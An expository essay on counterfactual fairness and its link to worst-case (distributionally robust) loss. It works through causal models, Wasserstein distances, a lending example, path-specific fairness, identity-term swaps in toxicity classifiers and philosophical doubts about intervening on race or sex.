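# Counterfactual Fairness and Worst-Case Robustness to Changes in Protected Attributes

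## Protected attributes, causal models and worst-case loss

Counterfactual fairness is a requirement on models that make predictions about people, such as a lender's forecast of whether an applicant will repay. A model meets it if the prediction for each person would have been the same had that person's race, sex or other protected attribute been different. Worst-case robustness, a requirement from optimization and statistics, means that a model's losses stay low even after an imagined adversary has altered the data as harmfully as possible within a fixed limit. Both requirements concern what a model does when its inputs change. If a model keeps its losses low under the worst change an adversary can make to protected attributes, is it also counterfactually fair to each person?

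Counterfactual fairness and worst-case robustness to changes in protected attributes are not equivalent in general. Whether they are equivalent depends on what the adversary may change, the penalty for each change, and whether the outcome changes along with the inputs. Making this precise requires definitions of fairness, a causal model, and a way to assign penalties to changes in data.

### Fairness between groups and between individuals

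Let A denote the protected attribute, X a person's other recorded features, Y the outcome and Ŷ the prediction. Deleting A from the data, the simplest proposal, fails because other features often predict A well. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these features redundant encodings.

Group fairness criteria compare statistics across groups instead. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups this means

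P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, even a perfect predictor violates parity when the groups have different outcome rates. For example, if 50% of one group and 20% of the other will repay, a perfect predictor approves 50% of the first group and 20% of the second.

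Their own criterion, equalized odds, requires Ŷ to be independent of A given Y, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. For loans, this means the approval rate must be the same in both groups among people who will repay, and likewise among people who will default.

Scores that people read as probabilities are calibrated if they match the observed rates in each group separately, so that about 70% of the applicants in a group who score 0.7 turn out positive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration conflicts with balance, a version of equalized odds for scores that requires people with the same outcome to receive the same average score whatever their group. Let s be the average score of people who turn out positive and r the average score of those who turn out negative. Balance requires s and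 r to be the same in both groups. In a group with base rate b, the fraction who turn out positive, the average score is bs + (1 − b)r. Calibration requires this average to equal b, so b(1 − s) = (1 − b)r. Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if s = 1 and r = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues point to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of rearrest. Critics objected that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, while later analyses found its scores equally well calibrated for both.

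All these criteria depend only on the joint distribution of outcome, attribute and prediction, so they cannot show how a gap in approval rates arose. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious. They show that no oblivious test can distinguish some situations that have different patterns of dependence, even though people may intuitively judge those situations differently.

Nor does a group average protect any particular member of the group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a condition on pairs of people. Their classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, so that a decision may involve chance. Given a metric d that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, the classifier must satisfy

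D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y,

where D is a distance between distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: outputs may differ by no more than inputs do. For a yes-or-no decision, with D the total variation distance, it says that two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in their chance of approval by at most ten percentage points. Some classifier always meets the condition, since one that treats everybody alike does so trivially. The lender then looks for the least costly classifier among those that comply, which is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

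The proposal depends on the metric d. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, perhaps imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organization, and they concede that justifying access to such a metric is among the hardest parts of their framework. Much of the later work on robustness and fairness has the same difficulty, because it also requires someone to decide which differences between people count.

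### Causal models and the three steps of a counterfactual

A causal model offers one principled way to say this. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the requirement of that name, building on the structural causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model has background variables, which no observed variable causes; observed variables; and an equation for each observed variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and its background terms. The variables that A affects, directly or through others, are called its descendants.

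An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting the cases in which the variable already has that value. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, give a small example with V₁ = U₁ and V₂ = V₁ + U₂. If we select the cases with V₂ = 0, we keep only those in which V₁ = −U₂. If we instead force V₂ to be 0, V₁ remains U₁, because changing an effect does not change its cause.

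A counterfactual goes further, since it concerns one particular case about which we already have evidence. Kusner and colleagues follow Pearl's three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence about the person to infer that person's background terms.
2. Action: replace the equation for the protected attribute with the new value.
3. Prediction: recompute the remaining variables from the altered equations and the inferred background terms.

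Consider a lender whose applicants follow a very simple model. The attribute A is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The background terms U and e are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), independent of A as well. The credit score and the outcome are

X = 2A + U,  Y = X + e.

The score is in arbitrary units, and Y is a continuous measure of repayment. Being in group 1 adds two points to the score, and A affects repayment only through the score.

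Suppose an applicant has A = 0 and X = 1. Abduction gives U = 1 − 2·0 = 1, action sets A to 1, and prediction gives X = 2·1 + 1 = 3. The applicant's counterfactual twin therefore has A = 1 and X = 3. The applicant scored one point above the group 0 average, so the twin scores one point above the group 1 average of 2. The twin is a version of the same person and need not resemble a typical member of group 1.

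The arithmetic is this simple because U enters additively, so A and X together determine it exactly. In many models, the evidence is consistent with several values of the background terms. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over those values, so the person has a distribution of counterfactual twins.

A more serious objection is that the lender must know the causal model. De Lara and colleagues note that this requires knowing the causal graph, the equations, and the distribution of the unobserved terms. They judge the approach appealing in theory but inadequate for practical deployment. The lending model simply assumes all three. If the true equation had been X = A + U, the same applicant's twin would have scored 2, and the lender could not have determined from the applicant's own record which equation was right.

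### Expected loss, worst-case loss and the Wasserstein ball

Research on robustness addresses a different problem, which is that the data a model trains on may differ from the data it will meet. Let Z stand for a complete data point (A, X, Y), θ for the model's adjustable parameters, and ℓ(θ, Z) for the loss, the penalty for the model's error on that point. Ordinary training picks the θ with the smallest expected loss, averaged over the observed distribution P̂. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that such solutions can be sensitive to errors in the distribution, a weakness known in machine learning as overfitting. Robust optimization, an older remedy, doesn't use probabilities. It lists the values the data might take and guards against the worst one. Because it treats every value equally, however unlikely, it can be far too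 cautious.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) sits between the two. It keeps averages, but lets the adversary choose the distribution Q over which to average, from a stated set 𝒬:

minimize over θ the maximum over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)].

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Much recent work instead defines 𝒬 as a neighborhood of the observed data, which requires a distance between distributions.

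The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is defined using a transport cost c(z, z′), the cost of turning data point z into z′. This cost is never negative, is zero when the point stays where it is, and may be infinite, which rules out the move. If the two distributions are pictured as piles of sand, a coupling is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other that specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The total cost of a plan is the sum of the amounts moved, each multiplied by its transport cost, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of any plan. If c is a metric raised to a power p, the p-th root of that lowest cost is called the p-Wasserstein distance.

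We can work through a small case by hand. Suppose a creditworthiness rating runs from 0 to 1. In distribution S, half of people have rating 0 and half have 0.4. In distribution T, a quarter have rating 0 and three quarters have 0.6. Let the distance of a move be the difference in rating. Once we choose the mass t that stays at 0, the two distributions determine the rest of the plan.

| Move | Price per unit | Mass moved | Mass in the cheapest plan | Cost |
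|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | t | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 − t | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 to 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 − t | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 + t | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The total mass times distance moved is 0.45 − 0.8t. It falls as t rises, and t cannot exceed 0.25, because T has only that much mass at 0. The 1-Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. If the distances moved are squared, the same plan still gives the smallest total, 0.11, so the 2-Wasserstein distance is √0.11, or about 0.33.

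The Wasserstein distance also limits how far a classifier that treats similar individuals similarly can depart from demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues, who call it the "earthmover distance", proved that when D is the total variation distance and d is a metric that never exceeds 1, the largest possible gap between two groups' approval rates under such a classifier is the Wasserstein distance between the groups. If S and T are the ratings of two groups, this distance is 0.25, so a classifier that meets the Lipschitz condition can approve them at rates at most 25 percentage points apart. A classifier that approves each person with probability equal to their rating reaches this limit, approving 20% of S and 45% of T. Individual fairness therefore guarantees similar approval rates only to the extent that the metric places the groups close together.

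A Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every distribution within distance δ of the observed one. If S is the observed distribution, the ball contains T whenever δ is at least 0.25. Suppose a lender refuses everyone and loses, in forgone business, an amount equal to each applicant's rating. The expected loss under S is 0.2. An adversary who changes a person's rating raises the loss by at most the size of the change, so a radius of 0.25 lets the average loss rise by at most 0.25. T reaches this limit, so the worst-case loss over the ball is 0.45. For the 1-Wasserstein ball, Kuhn and colleagues give the general bound as the expected loss plus the radius times the steepest rate at which the loss can change.

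Suppose the lender could also have every file examined individually at a flat cost of 0.3. On the observed data, refusing everyone has a lower expected loss (0.2) than examination (0.3). With δ = 0.25, the worst-case loss of refusing everyone rises to 0.45 while that of examination stays at 0.3, so DRO selects examination. The two policies tie at δ = 0.1. At a radius of zero the adversary can change nothing, and the worst-case loss is the expected loss on the observed data, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes.

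The radius limits the average cost over the population, but not the cost for any one person. If the cost equals the distance moved, a radius of 0.25 lets the adversary shift everyone by 0.25, or shift a quarter of the people by 1 and the rest not at all. Counterfactual fairness is meant to protect every individual, but a model can have a small worst-case expected loss and still treat a few people badly.

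The choice of transport cost matters more. In the lending model, if the cost is the difference in credit score and changes to A add nothing, the adversary can relabel the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1 as A = 1 and X = 1 at zero cost. Moving the applicant to the counterfactual twin, whose score is 3, has a cost of 2. If any change to A has infinite cost, both moves are impossible at every radius. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, choose a cost that is zero between a person and each counterfactual twin, so the adversary can reach the twins even at radius zero. Such a cost is not a metric, because it puts two different data points at distance zero. Many standard theorems of DRO, including versions of the duality formula that makes the worst case computable, assume that this never happens.

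## What is held fixed when a protected attribute is changed

People often describe counterfactual fairness as a test of whether a prediction changes when we change a person's race or sex and leave everything else about the person the same. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) describes it this way. Judges have used similar language about discrimination by employers. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) quotes a 1996 appeals court opinion whose central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same."

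These words describe the attribute-flip test. To run it on a model f that predicts from A and X, we change the recorded value of A, leave every other recorded feature alone, and compare the two predictions. The model passes if

f(a, x) = f(a′, x) for every x and every pair of values a and a′.

If only the protected attribute A is changed and all other inputs are held fixed, a model that does not receive A as an input passes automatically, however much its other inputs reveal about A. Counterfactual fairness instead holds fixed only what A does not affect and recomputes the rest. The two requirements conflict in the lending model, where the only linear predictors that satisfy both give everyone the same prediction.

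### The definition and the lemma on non-descendants

Let U stand for all the background terms of a causal model, and let Ŷ_{A←a}(U) be the prediction that results from setting A to a and recomputing every descendant of A. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every possible prediction y, and every value a′ that A could take,

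P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

On both sides of the condition, U is inferred from the person's actual record. The sides differ only in the value that the intervention gives to A, so the left side concerns the actual person and the right side concerns that person's counterfactual twins. When A and X determine U exactly, as in the lending model, the condition reduces to f(a, x) = f(a′, x′), where x′ are the twin's features. The flip test keeps the original features and requires f(a, x) = f(a′, x).

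In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) consider a classifier that gives a 27-year-old man with a yearly income of 65,000 a 60% chance of a loan. They reject calculating his chance had he been a woman by changing the gender entry and keeping the income, because gender affects job opportunities and his female counterpart would probably have a different income. They add that this method would make counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from individual fairness.

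Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. In the proof, abduction uses the same evidence whether A is then kept or changed, so the background terms have the same distribution in both cases. A does not appear in the equation of a non-descendant or of anything that causes it. Changing A therefore does not change the non-descendant's value, or any function of it. Background terms are themselves non-descendants, so a predictor may use them once the modeler has inferred them.

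The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a predictor that uses a descendant of A can still be counterfactually fair if the influence of A cancels out overall. The lemma also covers only the attributes listed as protected. If race is listed and the mother's race is not, a predictor can use the mother's race and still meet the condition. Kusner and colleagues regard this as a fault in the list, which they think should normally include the causes of any protected attribute.

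### The red car

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the cancellation with a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. With X for the preference for red cars and Y for the accident rate, a linear version of the story is

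X = αA + βU,  Y = γU.

Suppose the insurer leaves race out and fits a regression of Y on X alone. The coefficient on X is

λ = βγ·Var(U) / (α²·Var(A) + β²·Var(U)),

which is not zero. A driver's twin has a different X, so the twin gets a different prediction. With α = 2, β = γ = 1, Var(A) = 1/4 and Var(U) = 1, the coefficient is 0.5 and the predictions for the driver and the twin differ by 1.

Now suppose the insurer includes race. The regression gives

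Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU,

which is the same for the driver and the twin. The term in A subtracts exactly what race contributed to the preference for red cars. Leaving race out made the predictor unfair, and adding it made the predictor fair. The flip test gives the opposite verdicts. It passes the first predictor, which ignores A, and fails the second, whose prediction changes by −2 in the numerical case when someone edits the race entry.

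However, ordinary regression does not always find the fair predictor. It does here because race has no effect on accidents. In the lending model, A affects repayment through the credit score, and regressing Y on A and X gives Ŷ = X. This predictor is not counterfactually fair, so the lender has to impose counterfactual fairness as a separate requirement.

### Three levels of assumptions

How much of a person's record a fair predictor can use depends on how much the modeler assumes. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions and illustrate them with a survey of 21,790 American law students. The task is to predict first-year grades, and the protected attributes are race and sex.

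At level 1, the predictor uses only observed features that A does not affect. The modeler needs to know which features these are but doesn't need to know the equations. Many problems have few such features or none. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect both the students' earlier grades and their entrance exam scores, which leaves no features for a level 1 predictor to use.

Level 2 adds unobserved causes. In the law-school model, the unobserved cause is a student's knowledge, which affects earlier grades, exam scores and first-year grades. Each of these also depends on race, sex and chance. The modeler infers a probability distribution for each student's knowledge from the student's record and uses that distribution to make predictions.

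At level 3, the equations are deterministic except for additive error terms. For example, earlier grades equal a constant plus a contribution from race, a contribution from sex and an error term independent of both. The modeler regresses each feature on race and sex, takes the residuals as estimates of the error terms, and predicts from the residuals. In the lending model, this means predicting from U = X − 2A. Stronger assumptions let the predictor use more of the information in the record, although in the law-school data both fair models were less accurate than one that used race and sex directly. The assumptions are hard to check because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observable data.

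### Why no useful linear predictor passes both tests

Consider every linear predictor the lender could use:

Ŷ = t₀ + tA·A + tX·X.

In the flip test, A changes from 0 to 1 and X is held fixed, so the prediction changes by tA. The predictor passes only if tA = 0. In the counterfactual twin, the same change in A also raises X by 2, so the prediction changes by tA + 2tX. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if tA + 2tX = 0. If both conditions hold, then tA and tX are both 0 and the predictor always outputs the constant t₀.

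The table shows the predictions for the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1. The best prediction of repayment given A and X is X. The constant 1 is the average repayment in the population.

| Predictor | Applicant (A = 0, X = 1) | Flipped record (A = 1, X = 1) | Counterfactual twin (A = 1, X = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| X − 2A | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nonlinear predictors do not avoid this problem in practice. If a predictor passes the flip test, its prediction is a function g of the score alone, and counterfactual fairness then requires g(x) = g(x + 2) for every x. A nonconstant function that repeats every two points satisfies this, but it would give some applicants lower predictions than applicants with lower scores. If the prediction may never fall as the score rises, it must again be constant.

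The conflict arises because changing A while holding X fixed implies a different value of U. The applicant is one point above the group 0 average, but someone with A = 1 and X = 1 has U = −1 and is one point below the group 1 average. Kusner and colleagues observe the same thing in the model X = A + U, where a predictor based on U treats people with the same X but different values of A differently because they differ in U.

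Worst-case robustness also depends on what is held fixed. An adversary who may relabel applicants without changing their scores can exploit a predictor only through tA, while one who may replace applicants with their twins can exploit tA + 2tX. Training against either adversary can make the model more vulnerable to the other.

### Choosing which effects to let through

In the early 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. The standard explanation, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, is that departments admitted women at about the same rate as men or a slightly higher one, but women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place.

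If sex affects the choice of department, counterfactual fairness generally rules out a predictor that depends on the department, since an applicant might have chosen a different one had their sex been different. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) consider this too strict because they do not regard the effect of sex through department choice as unfair. *SPARC* (2024) gives a medical example in which some diseases occur mainly in one sex, so a predictor free of every effect of sex would lose legitimate information.

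Path-specific fairness relaxes the requirement by applying it only to the causal paths from A to the prediction that someone has judged unfair. The prediction must stay the same when A changes along those paths but keeps its actual value along the others.

To write this down, let M be a variable that lies on a path between A and the prediction, such as the credit score. Let Ŷ(a, M(a′)) be the prediction if A were a but M had the value it would have had under a′. Nabi and Shpitser use expressions of this kind to split the average effect of changing A from 0 to 1 into two parts:

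direct effect = E[Ŷ(1, M(0))] − E[Ŷ(0, M(0))],

indirect effect = E[Ŷ(1, M(1))] − E[Ŷ(1, M(0))].

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. For the linear lending predictor, the direct effect is tA and the indirect effect is 2tX. The flip test measures only the direct effect, while counterfactual fairness requires the total effect to be zero. Nabi and Shpitser read the appeals court's test as a test of the direct effect, in which the employee's race changes but the qualifications stay as they would have been under the actual race.

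A range of positions lies between the two. Suppose the lender finds that, of the 2 points that A adds to the score, 0.5 comes from differences in income, which it accepts, and 1.5 come from errors that credit bureaus make more often in the files of group 0, which it considers unfair. For the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1, changing A along the unfair paths alone gives A = 1 and X = 2.5. The predictor X − 1.5A gives 1 in both cases. More generally, if the lender considers k of the points unfair, and the direct path is also unfair, the fair predictor of this form is X − kA. Setting k = 0 gives a predictor that passes the flip test, and k = 2 gives one that is counterfactually fair. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that path-specific fairness reduces to counterfactual fairness when every path counts as unfair.

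The data cannot determine k, so someone still has to choose it. Nabi and Shpitser call this choice a domain-specific issue. For example, a physical fitness test may be a fair reason for men and women to have different hiring rates in construction, but not in accounting.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) propose two starting points for deciding which causal paths from A to the prediction are acceptable. A skeptic treats every path as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, which A influences in a way we accept. Department choice might be such a variable. Someone with a more benevolent view accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name, that should not affect the prediction. They also prove that the criteria Hardt and colleagues call oblivious cannot, in general, determine whether a predictor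 has an unresolved path.

Deleting a proxy does not always remove its influence on a prediction. Suppose a name W affects a recruiter's written assessment X, so that X = αA + βW + noise, and the predictor is λX + μW. If we set W to w, it contributes (μ + λβ)w to the prediction in total. Deleting the name sets μ to zero but leaves λβw in place. To remove the whole contribution, Kilbertus and colleagues set μ = −λβ, which gives the predictor λ(X − βW). As in the red-car example, the model has to use the suspect variable to cancel its influence.

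Nabi and Shpitser instead adjust the whole distribution. They look for the distribution closest to the observed one in which the effect along the unfair paths lies within chosen bounds, and they predict from that. Chiappa and Gillam object that this method has to average over every variable that A affects along an unfair path, which discards the information those variables carry about the individual. In the lending model, it would discard the score. They instead infer a person's error terms, recompute the affected variables without the unfair contributions, and predict from the results. In the lending model, this gives the predictor X − 1.5A, up to a constant, which keeps each applicant's U.

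Nabi and Shpitser bound an average effect, while the other method corrects each person's variables. Kusner and colleagues warn that the average effect can be zero even when a decision rule discriminates strongly against half the people and equally strongly in favor of the other half. Correcting for each person avoids this problem, but it relies on the equations being right for each person.

### Swapping names and words

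The best-known flip tests concern human decisions. In a 2004 experiment that Nabi and Shpitser cite, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under names that sounded either white or African American. The name stands in for race, so the experiment tests race's direct influence on the decision while holding the rest of the résumé fixed. This design has the large advantage of needing no causal model of applicants' lives, but for the same reason it cannot detect discrimination that affected the résumé earlier, through schooling or previous jobs. An employer who treats both names alike passes the test but may still rely on credentials that depend on race.

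Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied counterfactual fairness to classifiers that judge whether an online comment is toxic. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their requirement, counterfactual token fairness, allows the score to change by at most a set amount when one identity term replaces another. They acknowledge that this is narrower than counterfactual fairness in general, and their examples show why. "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" are counterparts, but swapping only the identity term in the first sentence gives "Jews go to church," which changes the attribute but keeps "church," a word that depends on it.

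They trained their models on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and compared three remedies. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data under the original labels. Logit pairing, which they borrowed from research on adversarial attacks, adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average |g(x) − g(x′)|,

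where g is the model's score before its conversion to a probability, x′ is a randomly swapped version of the comment x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The table gives the average change in predicted toxicity after a swap, for comments of at most ten words or word pieces. The first and third columns use 35 terms available during training, and the middle column uses terms that Garg and colleagues held back.

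| Method | Non-toxic comments, training terms | Non-toxic comments, held-back terms | Toxic comments, training terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

Blindness and logit pairing nearly eliminate the gap for terms the models were trained on, but improve it only slightly for new terms. A model can therefore pass a flip test on one list of words and do little better than before on another. Overall performance barely changed. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above non-toxic ones, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

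The last column of the table is less encouraging than it looks, because equal predictions are a mistake for some pairs. "That's so gay" is arguably more toxic than "That's so straight," because people use the first as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. Among toxic comments with identity terms, they found 83 that the baseline classified correctly and the logit-pairing model got wrong. One author judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterparts. The logit-pairing model was right and the baseline wrong on 20 others, none of which had asymmetric counterparts. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments did not fix this, because the model still learned to treat the identity terms as nearly interchangeable everywhere.

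In *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) combine swaps with attacks on accuracy. They start with pairs of texts that differ only in words such as "his" and "her" or "actor" and "actress." They then replace other words with synonyms, using different ones in each text, and look for replacements that make the model err or treat the pair differently. A separate language model checks that the replacements preserve the meaning. Under these attacks, four common text classifiers scored 0.972 to 0.977 for fairness, 0.700 to 0.717 for robustness, and 0.574 to 0.605 on a joint measure that requires predictions to be both correct and consistent. DistilBERT, a compact language model, had the highest robustness score but the lowest joint score.

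Li and colleagues also link robustness to fairness by proving that a model with a small enough worst-case error over swaps must nearly pass the flip test, provided the swaps don't change the correct label. If the model's predictions for a text and its swapped counterpart are both within ε of that label, then by the triangle inequality they are within 2ε of each other.

The assumption about labels is essential, but it fails for asymmetric pairs and for the twins in the lending model. In that model, a higher score brings higher repayment, so a perfectly accurate predictor would have to give the applicant and the twin different predictions.

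### Can race or sex be changed on its own?

All of these methods assume that we can change the protected attribute separately from its effects. Some philosophers and social scientists deny that this makes sense for race or sex. Kasirzadeh and Smart credit Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, with an earlier argument that the counterfactual causal model is the wrong way to detect discrimination in both law and social science.

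Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop the argument through modularity, the assumption that each equation in a causal model represents a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the others. The split between direct and indirect effects depends on this assumption. To measure the direct effect of sex on admission at Berkeley, we have to change sex while holding department choice fixed, and suppose that "sex" still means the same thing.

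Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an analogy. In their example, a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and another to "believes in papal infallibility." Under modularity, we could have all Catholics attend Saturday services at a synagogue instead without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd because such practices and beliefs are part of what being Catholic consists in, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than result from it. Individual exceptions, such as a Catholic who skips Mass, don't affect the argument, because Mass remains part of what the category means in society.

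They hold that sex works in the same way. The association of mathematics with men helps give sex its social meaning, which makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. If so, a diagram that shows department choice as a separate effect of sex is mistaken, because department choice is part of what sex is. They would instead diagram what constitutes the category and have people argue about which practices wrong its members.

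Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by asking what race would have to be for the counterfactual to make sense. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. On a constructivist view, race is a product of history and power, and we keep the concept to fight injustice. It is doubtful that we can vary race in one individual apart from that purpose. They reject the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated and potentially harmful.

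Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They consider it counterproductive to say that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, randomizing the names on job applications intervenes on the perception of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that this only protects a convenient assumption, since we cannot say what the perception of race is until we have said what race is.

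The objection affects some tests more than others. Part of Kasirzadeh and Smart's criticism concerns the assumption that everything else about the person stays the same, which the flip test makes but Kusner and colleagues' definition does not. Their question about what race is applies to both, but a flip test can do without an answer. Garg and colleagues point out that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity, so their intervention is well defined. Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on proxies such as names because interventions on race or gender are hard to conceive. These replies successfully defend the experiments, but they give up the claim about what would have happened to the same person as a member of another group, which counterfactual fairness was meant to capture.

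Counterfactual fairness is more vulnerable to this objection because it requires a number for how much the attribute adds to each descendant. Path-specific fairness also requires dividing that number among separate mechanisms. Pearl answered earlier, general doubts about modularity by arguing that a modeler can posit an intervention without being physically able to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that changing a constituent of a social category produces a different category, whose effects we do not know, so the difficulty is not merely practical. This seems right for constitutive features, though they do not claim that every disadvantage associated with a group is constitutive. An error in a credit file looks like an effect of discrimination, but it is much harder to decide whether the choice of a field of study is an effect of sex or part of what sex means socially.

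Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, defend the counterfactual standard as intuitive and close to American law, under which some cases depend on whether an outcome would have occurred but for a person's protected status. But they do not resolve the ambiguity about what is held fixed. In their example, a judge or an algorithm has rated Bob, a Black defendant, as high-risk. A White Bob might have been born to White parents, or his parents might themselves have been born to White parents. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighborhood or in a majority-White one.

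A lender would face the same question about an applicant. Suppose changing only the parents' race would add one point to the applicant's credit score X, and changing the neighborhood as well would add two points in total. The applicant has a different twin in each case, so X − A is fair if only the parents' race changes, and X − 2A is fair if both change. The coefficient on A in the lender's model therefore depends on which history the lender chooses to change, as well as on facts about credit scores.

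## Worst-case loss over a person's counterfactual twins

Once the lender has settled on a causal model, each applicant has a definite twin, and the lender can let an adversary choose which of the two records the model sees. Let V be a person's record (A, X), let V_a be the person's actual or twin record in group a, and let ℓ(h(v), y) be the penalty when a predictor h outputs h(v) and the outcome is y. The twin loss of h is

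L_twin(h) = E[ max over a of ℓ(h(V_a), Y) ].

For each person, we take the largest loss over the actual record and all the twins, then average over people. The adversary may change the record but not the outcome, so we compare the prediction for every version with the person's actual outcome. Ehyaei and colleagues, in their work on Wasserstein balls, call training against this loss counterfactually robust optimization.

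Counterfactual fairness compares predictions with each other, while the twin loss compares them with the outcome. Kusner and colleagues stress that their definition does not depend on how good a predictor is, so predicting 1 for everyone satisfies it. That predictor has a high twin loss because it is wrong about most people and equally wrong about their twins. Li and colleagues call this kind of failure "unrobust fair" and point out that tests of fairness alone do not detect it.

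### Why the best predictor is counterfactually fair

If a predictor is counterfactually fair, its twin loss equals its ordinary loss, because the adversary gains nothing by switching between records that get the same prediction. For any other predictor h, choose one group r as a reference and define a new predictor

h̃(v) = h(v_r),

which gives each person the prediction that h would give to that person's version in group r. With group 0 as the reference, the lender's predictor X becomes X − 2A, or U. The new predictor is counterfactually fair, since a person and all of that person's twins have the same version in group r. Its ordinary loss is the average of ℓ(h(V_r), Y), and V_r is one of the records the adversary could have chosen. Therefore

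ordinary loss of h̃ ≤ twin loss of h.

So the smallest twin loss any predictor can achieve equals the smallest ordinary loss among counterfactually fair predictors, and the best fair predictor attains it.

The proof assumes that the record determines the background terms exactly, so that people fall into separate families of twins, and that the model class contains h̃ whenever it contains h.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, prove a similar result for image classifiers. Their adversary rotates or shifts an image slightly and keeps its label. They assume the images divide into disjoint sets, each made up of transformed versions of the same image, much as people divide into families of twins. If the model class contains every function that is constant on each set, the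 minimizers of the worst-case loss are constant on each set.

In the lending model, with squared error as the loss, we can compute everything. Predicting X misses repayment by the noise e, so the ordinary loss is 1. For an applicant in group 0, the twin's score is two points higher, so the adversary chooses the larger of e² and (2 − e)². The twin is the worse record whenever e is below 1, which happens 84% of the time. The average of the maximum is

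1 + 4·E[max(0, 1 − e)] ≈ 1 + 4(1.083) ≈ 5.33,

and group 1 gives the same figure by symmetry. Predicting U + 1 misses by 1 − e in group 0 and by −1 − e in group 1. Its loss is 2, and the adversary cannot raise it.

| Predictor | Difference between twins | Ordinary loss | Twin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 5.33 |
| Halfway between X and U + 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.42 |
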